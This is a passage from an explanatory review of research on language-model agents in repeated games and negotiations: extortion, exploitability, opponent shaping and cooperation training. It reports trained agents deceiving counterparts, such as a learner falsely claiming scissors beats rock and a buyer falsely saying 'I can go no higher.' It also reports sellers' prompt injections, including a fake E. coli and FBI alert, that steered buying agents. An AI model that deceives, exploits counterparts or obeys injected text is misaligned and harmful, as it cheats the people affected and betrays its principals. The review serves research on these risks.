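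The victim's only escape is to refuse the extortioner's terms and hope that it notices and lowers its multiple. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal can work only if the extortioner is still adjusting its strategy in response to the victim's play. If its strategy is fixed, the victim loses points by refusing and gets no better terms.

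### Five small models against extortionate and generous opponents

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE* (Social Dynamics Evaluation), ran language models against four zero-determinant opponents, two extortionate and two generous. The strong extortioner is the one in the first table above, and the mild one has a multiple of 1.5. The generous opponents always cooperate in the first round and after any round in which both players cooperated, and they never finish ahead in the long run.

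Each match lasted 30 rounds, and each model played 50 matches against each opponent. The prompt included the exact length of the game, all earlier moves of the match and an instruction to maximise the model's total score. The five models have open weights and are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and two are standard instruction-tuned models.

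Jung and colleagues computed two measures from the rates at which a model cooperated:

regime discrimination = rate with generous opponents − rate with extortionate opponents

conditional cooperation drop = rate after both cooperated − rate after only the opponent defected

Tit-for-tat would score about 0.9 on the first and exactly 1 on the second.

| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
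|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B with long-horizon framing | Reasoning | +0.80 | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with long-horizon framing | Instruction-tuned | −0.10 | −0.18 |

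Llama cooperated slightly more with extortioners than with generous partners, and it cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Gemma behaved almost the same way with both kinds of opponent. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance.

Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem. In its written reasoning, it often let *p* be the chance that the opponent would cooperate, calculated that cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, and defected because the second is always larger. This is correct for a single round, but in a repeated game *p* depends on the model's earlier moves. The strong extortioner cooperates more than half the time after the model has cooperated, and never after the model has defected. Against extortioners, the reasoning models' matches mostly ended near mutual defection, at about 1 point a round for each side.

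Short-horizon defection also lowers both players' scores when the partner is friendly. A player that always defects against the strongly generous opponent averages about 2.23 points a round, but could have averaged 3 by cooperating. The generous partner's average falls from 3 to 0.69.

To test whether the reasoning models were unable to reciprocate or were just thinking one round ahead, the researchers added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the whole game. They tried it on one model of each type. Qwen3-8B's discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous opponents. Its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed quickly. Llama hardly changed. The paper's summary table compares Qwen3-8B's 0.80 with the average of 0.29 for all three reasoning models, which makes the improvement look about twice as large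 as it was.

One sentence fixes much of the problem in Qwen3-8B, which is good news for developers. Five models are too few to establish a difference between the two kinds of training, and Olmo, a reasoning model, distinguishes no better than Gemma. Model size may matter more than the kind of training. Four of the five larger models that Pal and colleagues questioned would score 1 on the conditional cooperation drop, and Llama 3.3 70B would score 0.74, although Pal and colleagues used different prompts.

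### Whether giving in is a mistake

Full cooperation earns the victim the most points in a long game against an extortioner, although the word "compliance" suggests an error. With exactly 30 rounds, the best reply to the strong extortioner is to cooperate in the first 29 and defect in the last. A victim that cooperates throughout can expect about 55 points, while one that always defects gets about 30. The extortioner gets about 113 from the cooperative victim, but the models were told only to maximise their own total.

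The best reply to the generous opponents is also to cooperate until the last round. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore treat all four opponents alike and score close to zero on regime discrimination. So would a model that cooperated blindly or always defected. Jung and colleagues recognise that blind cooperation and constant defection look the same on this measure, but they don't discuss the possibility that a low score reflects self-interested play.

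Their comparison of payoffs has a similar weakness, because they take an extortioner's lead over a model as a sign that the model is vulnerable. In a long game against an extortioner with a multiple of 3, the lead is always twice the amount by which the victim's payoff exceeds 1 point, so a victim that earns more falls further behind.

Even so, Llama's play doesn't look strategic. A player trying to maximize points has no reason to cooperate less after mutual cooperation than after a betrayal. An opponent that always defects would distinguish blind compliance from self-interest, because cooperating with it never earns more points than defecting, but none of the four opponents always defected. For now, the low scores of Llama and Gemma are good evidence that these models don't reciprocate, but much weaker evidence that they lose points as a result.

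People faced with the same four strategies behave differently from both kinds of model. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds for real money. They did not know that their opponent was a computer program, or how long the game would last. The students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with extortioners and 67.7 per cent with generous opponents. Their discrimination on Jung and colleagues' measure is therefore about 0.34, almost the same as DeepSeek's and well below Qwen3-8B's.

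A student who resisted the strong extortioner by cooperating 10 per cent less lost about 1.1 cents a round, while the extortioner lost about 2.9. A third of the students facing extortioners refused to cooperate at all in the last ten rounds. The extortioners still finished ahead of every opponent, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones.

Hilbe and colleagues read this as punishment motivated by fairness. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports an experiment with the opposite ranking, and suggests that the students may have had too little opportunity to learn which choices earned more. The published version by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) has a more cautious title, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Hilbe and colleagues had already considered slow learning, but argued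 that students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

Punishing a fixed program can't change its behaviour, and punishing a determined person may not work either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for being competitive. Their partners resisted at a cost to themselves, but the extortionate players did not become more cooperative. Without the bonus, these players would have earned less than generous ones.

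If an agent meets an inflexible extortioner only once, giving in probably serves its owner best. That changes if other counterparts can learn that the agent gives in, as they can when a company runs thousands of copies of it.

### Reputation and committed cooperators

Jung and colleagues also tested whether models use information about strangers. In 1,000 one-round games, the prompt showed the stranger's recent moves and a public score between −5 and +5, with higher scores for more cooperative behaviour. The rate of cooperation was higher with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, by 0.53 for the reasoning models and 0.37 for the instruction-tuned models.

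Taken together, the instruction-tuned models cooperated less with strangers who had bad records, even though they had barely distinguished extortioners from generous partners over 30 rounds. One explanation is that a score of −4 is easier to interpret than an extortioner's behaviour. The strong extortioner cooperates with a cooperative victim in nearly two rounds out of three, so it can look like an unreliable partner.

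Half of these prompts told the model that its choice would go on its public record, and the other half said the choice would be anonymous. Making the choice public raised cooperation by 0.12 in the reasoning models and by 0.04 in the instruction-tuned ones. When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with the top score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting the most trustworthy partners.

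A further test put five copies of a model into a small society. In each episode, every pair played ten rounds. Agents saw anonymous records of past play but could not recognise partners from earlier episodes. In some societies, two of the five had a prompt telling them to be "resilient cooperators", who treat an occasional defection as a mistake and punish it only briefly. This tested whether the other three, which did not have the prompt, would then cooperate more.

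| Model | Change in cooperation by the unprompted agents |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.12 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.12 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | −0.09 |

Llama and Gemma cooperated less when they were around committed cooperators, which suggests that they are not simply compliant. Free-riding would explain this, but so would inconsistency. In every model, the resilient cooperators cooperated less in the mixed society than in one made up entirely of resilient cooperators, with a drop of 0.24 for Gemma. An instruction to keep cooperating is evidently less effective when the partners don't share it.

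### Predictable choices

Predictability can help in a social dilemma, and Axelrod credited part of tit-for-tat's success to its clarity. But it is a weakness when interests are opposed. For example, a tax authority that always audits in the same month deters few tax evaders.

Foster's version of matching pennies makes one prize much larger than the rest. With a base prize of $10 and the largest prize at $80, the payoffs are:

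| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

Row does better when the moves match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, no matter how large its prize for Top is, because any other mix would give Column one better reply. Column plays Left one time in eight. Row then averages $18.75 and Column $15.

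When the six models reasoned but had no random-number tool, they played Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies in this version. A Column player that knows this will always play Right, so the model never gets the $80 prize it plays Top for. Column then earns close to $20, a third more than in equilibrium, and the model earns about $10.

Averaged over both roles, three sizes of the largest prize and different wordings, an opponent fitted to each model's choices gained the following over its equilibrium payoff:

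| Model | Gain without a random-number tool | Gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |

This is stronger evidence than the results from *SODE*, because the models are recent and all of them were exploitable without the tool. They usually failed despite understanding the game. In the sample of replies Foster read, all those from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 gave the correct equilibrium or its main parts, then argued for one particular move. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then chose Top because it had to pick something.

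The random-number tool largely fixes this, provided the model uses it. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision. Gemma 4 used it in 98 per cent of decisions when Row's largest prize was twice the base prize, but in only 7 per cent when that prize was four or eight times the base. Gemma 4 therefore mostly stopped randomising when one move looked more attractive, which is when an opponent could best predict its choice.

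Showing a model its own past choices did not make it less predictable. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster asked the models to choose between two letters ten times in a row, giving each letter equal probability, while their earlier choices remained visible. Five of the six switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. They chose the two letters almost equally often overall, but predicting a switch each time would usually have been correct.

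Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice, so an attacker can use what it learned from one copy against the others. Two copies playing as Row with the same prompt and no tool agreed at least 83 per cent of the time in every version of the game, except for Gemini in one version.

Two features limit what these results imply for bargaining. Each decision was a one-off, and the "opponent" was a calculation on recorded replies, so no model could detect exploitation and adapt to it. The game is also pure conflict, so defending against exploitation cannot damage cooperation. This resembles negotiation when an agent has to conceal its lowest acceptable price, but not when it is deciding whether to honour a deal.

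Older models were rigid in a related way. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose 100 times between two planets, each of which paid out a quarter of the time. People tended to switch after a run of failures, while GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 explored briefly, then mostly stayed with a planet that had paid. Gemini-1.5 earned as much as people did, so the habit did no harm while the payouts were random.

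A language model's responsiveness to rewards becomes a liability when someone else controls them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each model's choices. They then trained an adversary against the imitation, where it learned to steer those choices by deciding which ones to reward. The adversary faced the real model only after this training, so an attacker using this method can practise for as long as it likes without the target seeing it.

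### Sellers that manipulate buying agents

A buying agent also has to deal with what sellers write. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The customers' agents had instructions to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

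Some businesses put manipulative text into their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up customer reviews, or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model behind a customer's agent. The basic form instructed the agent always to choose the business that wrote it. The strong form was a fake emergency alert claiming that one competitor had an *E. coli* outbreak and that the FBI was investigating the others.

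| Buyer's model | Invented awards, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strong form |
| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments to the manipulator | Often took all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear increase, especially from awards and reviews | Often took all payments |
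| Qwen3-4B | Clear increase, especially from awards and reviews | Often took all payments |

Bansal and colleagues report a mean payment of 1.6 out of a possible 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash under the strong injection in the restaurant market, but they don't make clear who received the money. InfoQ (2025) describes the injection as affecting payments to honest businesses. Qwen3-14B appeared safe from manipulation only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

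Microsoft Research has since described the vulnerable models as "smaller" and contrasted them with frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that this kind of exploitation fades as models improve. The ranking of the models is consistent with this, but all of them are at least a year old, and the attacks were crude. The businesses wrote their descriptions once and never revised them based on what worked, whereas Wang, Politi and colleagues let their attacker improve its prompts between negotiations. The buyers did not learn from earlier purchases either, so the experiment could not test whether a cheated customer would return to the same business.

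A seller could also profit without writing anything false, by making the first offer. In a separate test by Bansal and colleagues, every model acting as a buyer strongly favoured the first of several offers. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time. GPT-4.1 showed the least bias when hiring contractors, accepting the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

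Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulative text but still tended to take the first offer it received. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but it lets a business with a worse offer win by replying sooner. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit partly explains why customers did worse when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

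## The case for training agents to cooperate without being exploited

Some researchers propose retraining exploitable agents so that they learn from experience when to cooperate and when to stop. The simplest kind of training makes agents more selfish, and most of this research is about what to add to it. The best agents so far cooperate with copies of themselves and lose little to greedy partners. These results come from small models in two-player games, and closely related methods also produce very effective exploiters.

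### How learning agents end up defecting

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make it more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than usual. Researchers call this naive multi-agent reinforcement learning when several agents each learn this way from their own rewards. It is naive because each agent's update treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, even though they are learning too.

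Suppose two agents start playing the prisoner's dilemma with random moves, and neither responds to the other yet. Against a counterpart that cooperates half the time, defecting earns an average of 3 points a round and cooperating earns 1.5, so both agents shift towards defection. If one of them had rewarded cooperation and punished defection, the other might have learned to cooperate, and both would have ended up with more points. But each agent's learning update ignores this benefit because it depends on how the other agent learns.

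In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners ended up averaging −1.98, which is almost constant defection.

Language models start with cooperative habits, but small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families still learned to play greedily when Piche and colleagues gave them the same kind of training. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's score started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In two games about dividing goods, the Qwen models did better for a while and then collapsed, while Llama and Gemma went straight to greedy play. The prompts asked the agents only to maximise their own points. A company that trained its purchasing agent to save money could unintentionally get a greedy agent in the same way.

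### LOLA and opponent shaping

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, known as LOLA, was to include the counterpart's learning in the calculation. Write θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> for the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and *V*<sub>1</sub> for the first agent's expected payoff. A naive learner changes θ<sub>1</sub> to increase

*V*<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>)

while a LOLA agent changes θ<sub>1</sub> to increase

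*V*<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> + Δθ<sub>2</sub>)

where Δθ<sub>2</sub> is the next step the counterpart will take to improve its own payoff. That step depends on what the first agent is doing, so the first agent can pick a strategy partly because it makes the counterpart learn something useful. This is opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on how a learning counterpart will behave later.

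Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat without being programmed to. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28. The naive learner did worse, at −1.54, but still better than the −1.99 it got against another naive learner. Foerster and colleagues described LOLA as a way to exploit naive learners, and expected that someone would find a way to exploit LOLA in turn.

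LOLA assumes that its counterpart is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it could shape the other without being shaped itself. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for a language model with billions of them.

### Advantage Alignment, term by term

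Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment, which an overlapping group of researchers had developed for small networks. The advantage of a move is how much better it turned out than the average for that situation, counting later rounds as well. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage with a credit:

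credit in round *t* = *A*<sub>*t*</sub> + β × γ × *B*<sub>*t*</sub> × *P*<sub>*t*</sub>

- *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's own advantage in that round, as in ordinary training.
- *B*<sub>*t*</sub> is the counterpart's advantage in the same round.
- *P*<sub>*t*</sub> adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. It is positive if things have been going well for the agent.
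- γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts distant rounds.
- β sets the strength of the added term. With β at zero, the method is ordinary training.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. In a hypothetical example with these values, a concession loses the agent 1 point and gains the counterpart 3, so *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is −1 and *B*<sub>*t*</sub> is 3. If the agent's only earlier advantage was +2, in the previous round, then *P*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1.8 and the credit is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8, or +1.43, so training makes the concession more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the credit is −3.43, and training makes the concession much less likely.

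An agent trained this way is generous after it has done well but not after it has done badly. A counterpart learning at the same time then finds that it does better by treating the agent well.

If β, which sets the strength of the added term, is too small, the agents become greedy as before. If it is too large, they learn to increase the added term by doing badly themselves, which works because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably kept the agents from learning to play greedily in each game.

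The calculation also needs the counterpart's rewards, which are available in a simulation but not in a real negotiation, so the method suits training before release. Once trained, the agent sees only what any player would. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) tries to sustain cooperation and resist exploitation with an agent that learns only from its own reward.

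### Two changes for language models

Computing an advantage requires an average to compare with. The usual approach trains a second network to predict this average, but that tends to be unstable with language models. Another approach samples several replies at every turn, which takes too much computation in a long conversation. Piche and colleagues instead ran whole games several times with the same random draws and compared each run with the average of the others, which they call a group-relative baseline. If four runs of one game earn 60, 50, 40 and 30 points from some round onwards, the last three average 40, so the first run's advantage there is 60 − 40, or +20. Luck in the draw cancels out because it is the same in every run.

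They also kept a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. The agent played its current self in half of the training games and a version from the buffer in the other half. Agents that play only their latest version can become good against it but bad against older ones. Storing many versions took little space because each was a small add-on to the same base model. The buffer did not produce cooperation on its own, as the agents still failed to learn it in three runs with β at zero.

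### One round of Trust-and-Split

The prisoner's dilemma has no conversation, so Piche and colleagues designed Trust-and-Split, a game in which the players have to talk. In each of the ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each and then both say how many coins they want to keep. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. After each round, both players see the hands and the claims.

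Suppose Alice has paper and Bob has scissors. Scissors beats paper, so the coins are worth 10 each to Bob and 1 each to Alice.

| Claims | Alice's points | Bob's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice claims 0, Bob claims 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both claim 10, so each gets 5 | 5 | 50 | 55 |

If Alice claims all ten coins, she gains 5 points and Bob loses 50. Each player averages 50 points a round if both always leave the coins to whoever values them more, since the winning hand passes back and forth, but only 27.5 if both always claim everything. Players can also lie about their hands, because neither sees the other's until the round is over.

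### Cooperators, greedy agents and aligned agents

Piche and colleagues trained three kinds of agent from Qwen-2.5-7B. Greedy agents learned from their own points, and cooperators learned from the sum of both players' points. Aligned agents learned with Advantage Alignment, and their scores are averaged over eight training runs. The table shows the average points per round that each agent on the left earned against each agent at the top.

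| | Against cooperators | Against greedy agents | Against aligned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| **Greedy agent** | 50.6 | about 27.5 | 30.0 |
| **Aligned agent** | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Training agents to maximize the group's total did not teach them to protect themselves. These cooperators scored almost perfectly with each other but lost about two thirds of their points to greedy agents. A cooperator that claimed every coin whenever it had the winning hand would still have averaged 25 points against a greedy agent, so these cooperators must have given coins away even when they valued them more than the greedy agents did.

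The greedy agents earned 50.6 points from cooperators, only 0.7 more than the 49.9 they would have earned by cooperating, while the cooperators lost more than 32. Measuring exploitability only by the exploiter's gain over mutual cooperation can therefore miss nearly all of the harm.

Aligned agents earned 26.2 against greedy agents, about 1 point less than the 27.5 they would have earned by being greedy too. With each other they earned 41.6, still short of 50. Much of that shortfall comes from two of the eight training runs, which ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5 with themselves, the other six averaged about 46. The two failed runs may also explain why aligned agents earned more than the cooperators they played, 44.9 to 37.1. If those runs behaved like ordinary greedy agents, the agents from the other six and their cooperating partners earned almost the same, about 43 each.

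The table shows that a developer's best choice between greedy and aligned training depends on the other agents in the market. Greedy training does slightly better among greedy agents (27.5 vs. 26.2), but aligned training does much better among aligned agents (41.6 vs. 30.0). In a market with only these two kinds, aligned training does better overall once roughly one counterpart in ten is aligned. Among unconditional cooperators, greedy training does best.

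Two failures in eight is tolerable, because a developer would see them during training and could discard them. But other results also suggest that the method is fragile. Training broke down with another model, Olmo 3 7B. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the original small-network version of Advantage Alignment in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, but it failed their checks and they left it out of their comparison.

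### Learning to exploit a fixed model

In the same study, Piche and colleagues trained a greedy learner directly against fixed models. They did three runs against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, and one against GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family and the only closed commercial model they tested. Both models used low reasoning effort.

The 7-billion-parameter learner learned to exploit both GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B. Against GPT-5 nano, it played badly at first, started to win after about 150 training steps, and then steadily increased its lead. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules of rock-paper-scissors. It told GPT-5 nano that scissors beats rock and claimed most of the coins, and GPT-5 nano agreed. GPT-OSS-120B fell for the same trick. In the published example, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player might be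 lying. The attack on GPT-5 nano took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $300 in usage fees.

These victims were small models or did little reasoning, and a current frontier model would probably not accept that scissors beats rock. But the learner came up with this lie on its own, and a learner might still find a subtler one that works.

Piche and colleagues then trained a new greedy learner against a fixed aligned agent. The learner ended up cooperating because that earned more than anything else it tried. This is better evidence of robustness than the scores against ready-made greedy agents, since the learner could search for a weakness. But it was only one kind of learner, trained to increase its own score. The study doesn't guarantee worst-case performance or test an adversary that would accept a low score to cause harm.

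### Steering another model's learning

LOLA needs access to its counterpart's parameters or a model of the counterpart. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, asked whether a language model could shape another one just by playing against it. In their method, ShapeLLM, a naive learner updates its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper updates only after five episodes, so its reward includes the effects of how the learner changed in between. The shaper's prompt also includes a running count of outcomes across the episodes.

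Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a very small model. The games included chicken, where the player who refuses to swerve wins unless both refuse, and the stag hunt, where hunting the stag together gives the highest payoff but hunting it alone gives nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player received 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

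| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up cooperating almost all the time with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. The learner could have earned 1 point a round by defecting, so it would presumably have switched eventually if it had kept training. The experiment doesn't show how long such exploitation can last.

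A naive learner given a similar count of outcomes within each episode did not become a shaper, so the extra information alone does not explain the effect. The effect also persisted across changes to the prompt, although presenting the payoffs as a table reduced the shaper's score to 3.50.

The last two rows show the method steering a learner towards cooperation. In the stag hunt, 90 per cent of naive pairs had settled on the safe option with a low payoff, and the shaper moved every run to the better one. In the final row, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. Nearly every round then ended in mutual cooperation. When they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' points, the equilibrium moved to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects, much as the cooperators in Trust-and-Split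 were exploited.

The same procedure can produce an agent that bullies its counterparts or one that improves their behavior, depending on the reward its owner chooses. An agent is vulnerable to this attack if its developer keeps training it on its past interactions, even if the attacker has no access to its weights or rewards. Keeping the weights fixed after release prevents the attack.

### A buyer trained on the money it saves

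Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked with something closer to real commerce. They trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B to haggle over 802 products from Amazon listings and tested it on 128 others. The seller in training was the same base model, with software that stopped it from selling below its cost. "Verifiable" means that a formula computes the reward from the outcome, so no person or model has to judge the conversation:

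reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

With a budget of $50, a seller's cost of $30 and a price of $35, the reward is 15/20, or 0.75. The reward is 0 for walking away and −1 for offering more than the budget.

The buyer went through four phases. It first learned to open with very low offers. Sellers then began to walk away, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Next, it made more reasonable opening offers and conceded when it had to. Finally, it lowered its opening offers again, but now argued well enough to keep sellers talking, and about 90 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. In one test with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and reached $56 by its second offer. The trained buyer opened at $10 and closed at $30, after falsely telling the seller, "I can go no higher."

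The table compares the trained buyer's average reward with that of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, the best untrained buyer. Prompts made some sellers plead desperately, threaten and insult the buyer, or refuse nearly every offer.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 |
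| GPT-5.4, which the buyer had not met in training | 0.408 | 0.182 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the other models' results with begging sellers to artificial empathy. Their numbers don't really support this for GPT-5.4, which lost about 5 per cent of its reward when the seller begged, while the trained buyer lost about 9 per cent. The trained buyer still earned more than GPT-5.4 with begging sellers, but only because it earned more in every condition. When the seller used insults, GPT-5.4 lost more than two thirds of its reward and the trained buyer lost about one third, so the training does seem to have made the buyer less susceptible to insults.

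Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer closed 75.0 per cent of deals, compared with 91.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 as buyer. Every deal divides the same total between the two sides, and every failure wastes it. The trained buyer took a much larger share of a smaller total, and the seller paid for both. (The paper also gives 0.408 as the share of savings in completed deals only. Both figures can't be right when a quarter of the negotiations failed. If the reward is the wrong one, it should be about 0.31, which is still well ahead.)

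This buyer resists pressure, but it has not learned to cooperate. Its reward gives no weight to the seller's gains, and each negotiation is a one-off, so a bad reputation never hurts it. Two agents like this might well deadlock more often than two ordinary models.

### Unseen partners and unseen games

Some researchers doubt that agents need special methods to learn to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train small sequence models, which, like language models, can adapt to what they have just seen. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy whose probabilities were chosen at random, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The agents learned to cooperate, but they learned to defect when the researchers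 removed the fixed strategies or told each agent whom it was facing.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, each of which they tested. An agent that faces varied partners has to work out whom it is playing and adapt during the game. An agent that adapts can be extorted, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to take the larger share. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. On this account, agents learn to cooperate because they are exploitable, and an agent that still adapts within a conversation may remain open to extortion after training.

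This fits with Piche and colleagues' finding that their buffer did not produce cooperation by itself. The agent's own past versions in the buffer probably vary much less than random strategies do. A more varied pool is worth testing on language models because it is simpler than Advantage Alignment and does not need other agents' rewards.

Training has so far transferred better to new partners than to new games. Liu and colleagues' buyer coped with a stronger seller and with hostile sellers, but always in the same haggling task. Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each of their two-player games. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the Advantage Alignment update for larger groups, which adds one term for every other agent. None of these studies tested trained language models with many held-out partners and settings, as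 the Concordia contest does.

Lee and colleagues did test new games, though with small networks. They trained a learning rule on the prisoner's dilemma alone, then tested it in chicken and the stag hunt. It worked in both, but rules trained on those games did better. In one version of the chicken tournament, the rule trained on chicken scored 2.11 points a round, compared with 1.81 for the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, where a player wins or loses 1 point a round, they repeatedly trained opponents to exploit the rule and added them to its practice partners. This reduced its exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

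Their rule also treats different partners very differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reached mutual cooperation with a copy of itself in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds, but with a naive learner it ended up cooperating 16.4 per cent of the time while the learner cooperated 92.9 per cent. Lee and colleagues also replayed these pairings with the rule using its final strategy, unchanged, from the first match onwards. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so the exploitation depended on how the rule's play had changed over the matches, not only on its final strategy. A developer that tested such an agent only against its own copies would see nearly perfect cooperation and could unknowingly release an agent that exploits other partners.

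## The case for changing the rules under which agents meet

Retaliation and retraining can protect an agent, but neither gives its owner control over the agents it will meet. Some researchers would rather change the rules of the interaction so that even a selfish counterpart does best by cooperating. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that in an open market we can't count on every company telling its agent to behave well, or on such an instruction lasting once selfish agents earn more.

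*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares four kinds of rule, called cooperation mechanisms. A mechanism must leave agents free to act as they would have without it, and it can't add points to the game from outside. Some of these rules work very well among models told to maximise their own points. There is much less evidence about how well they work against an adversary.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

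In the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

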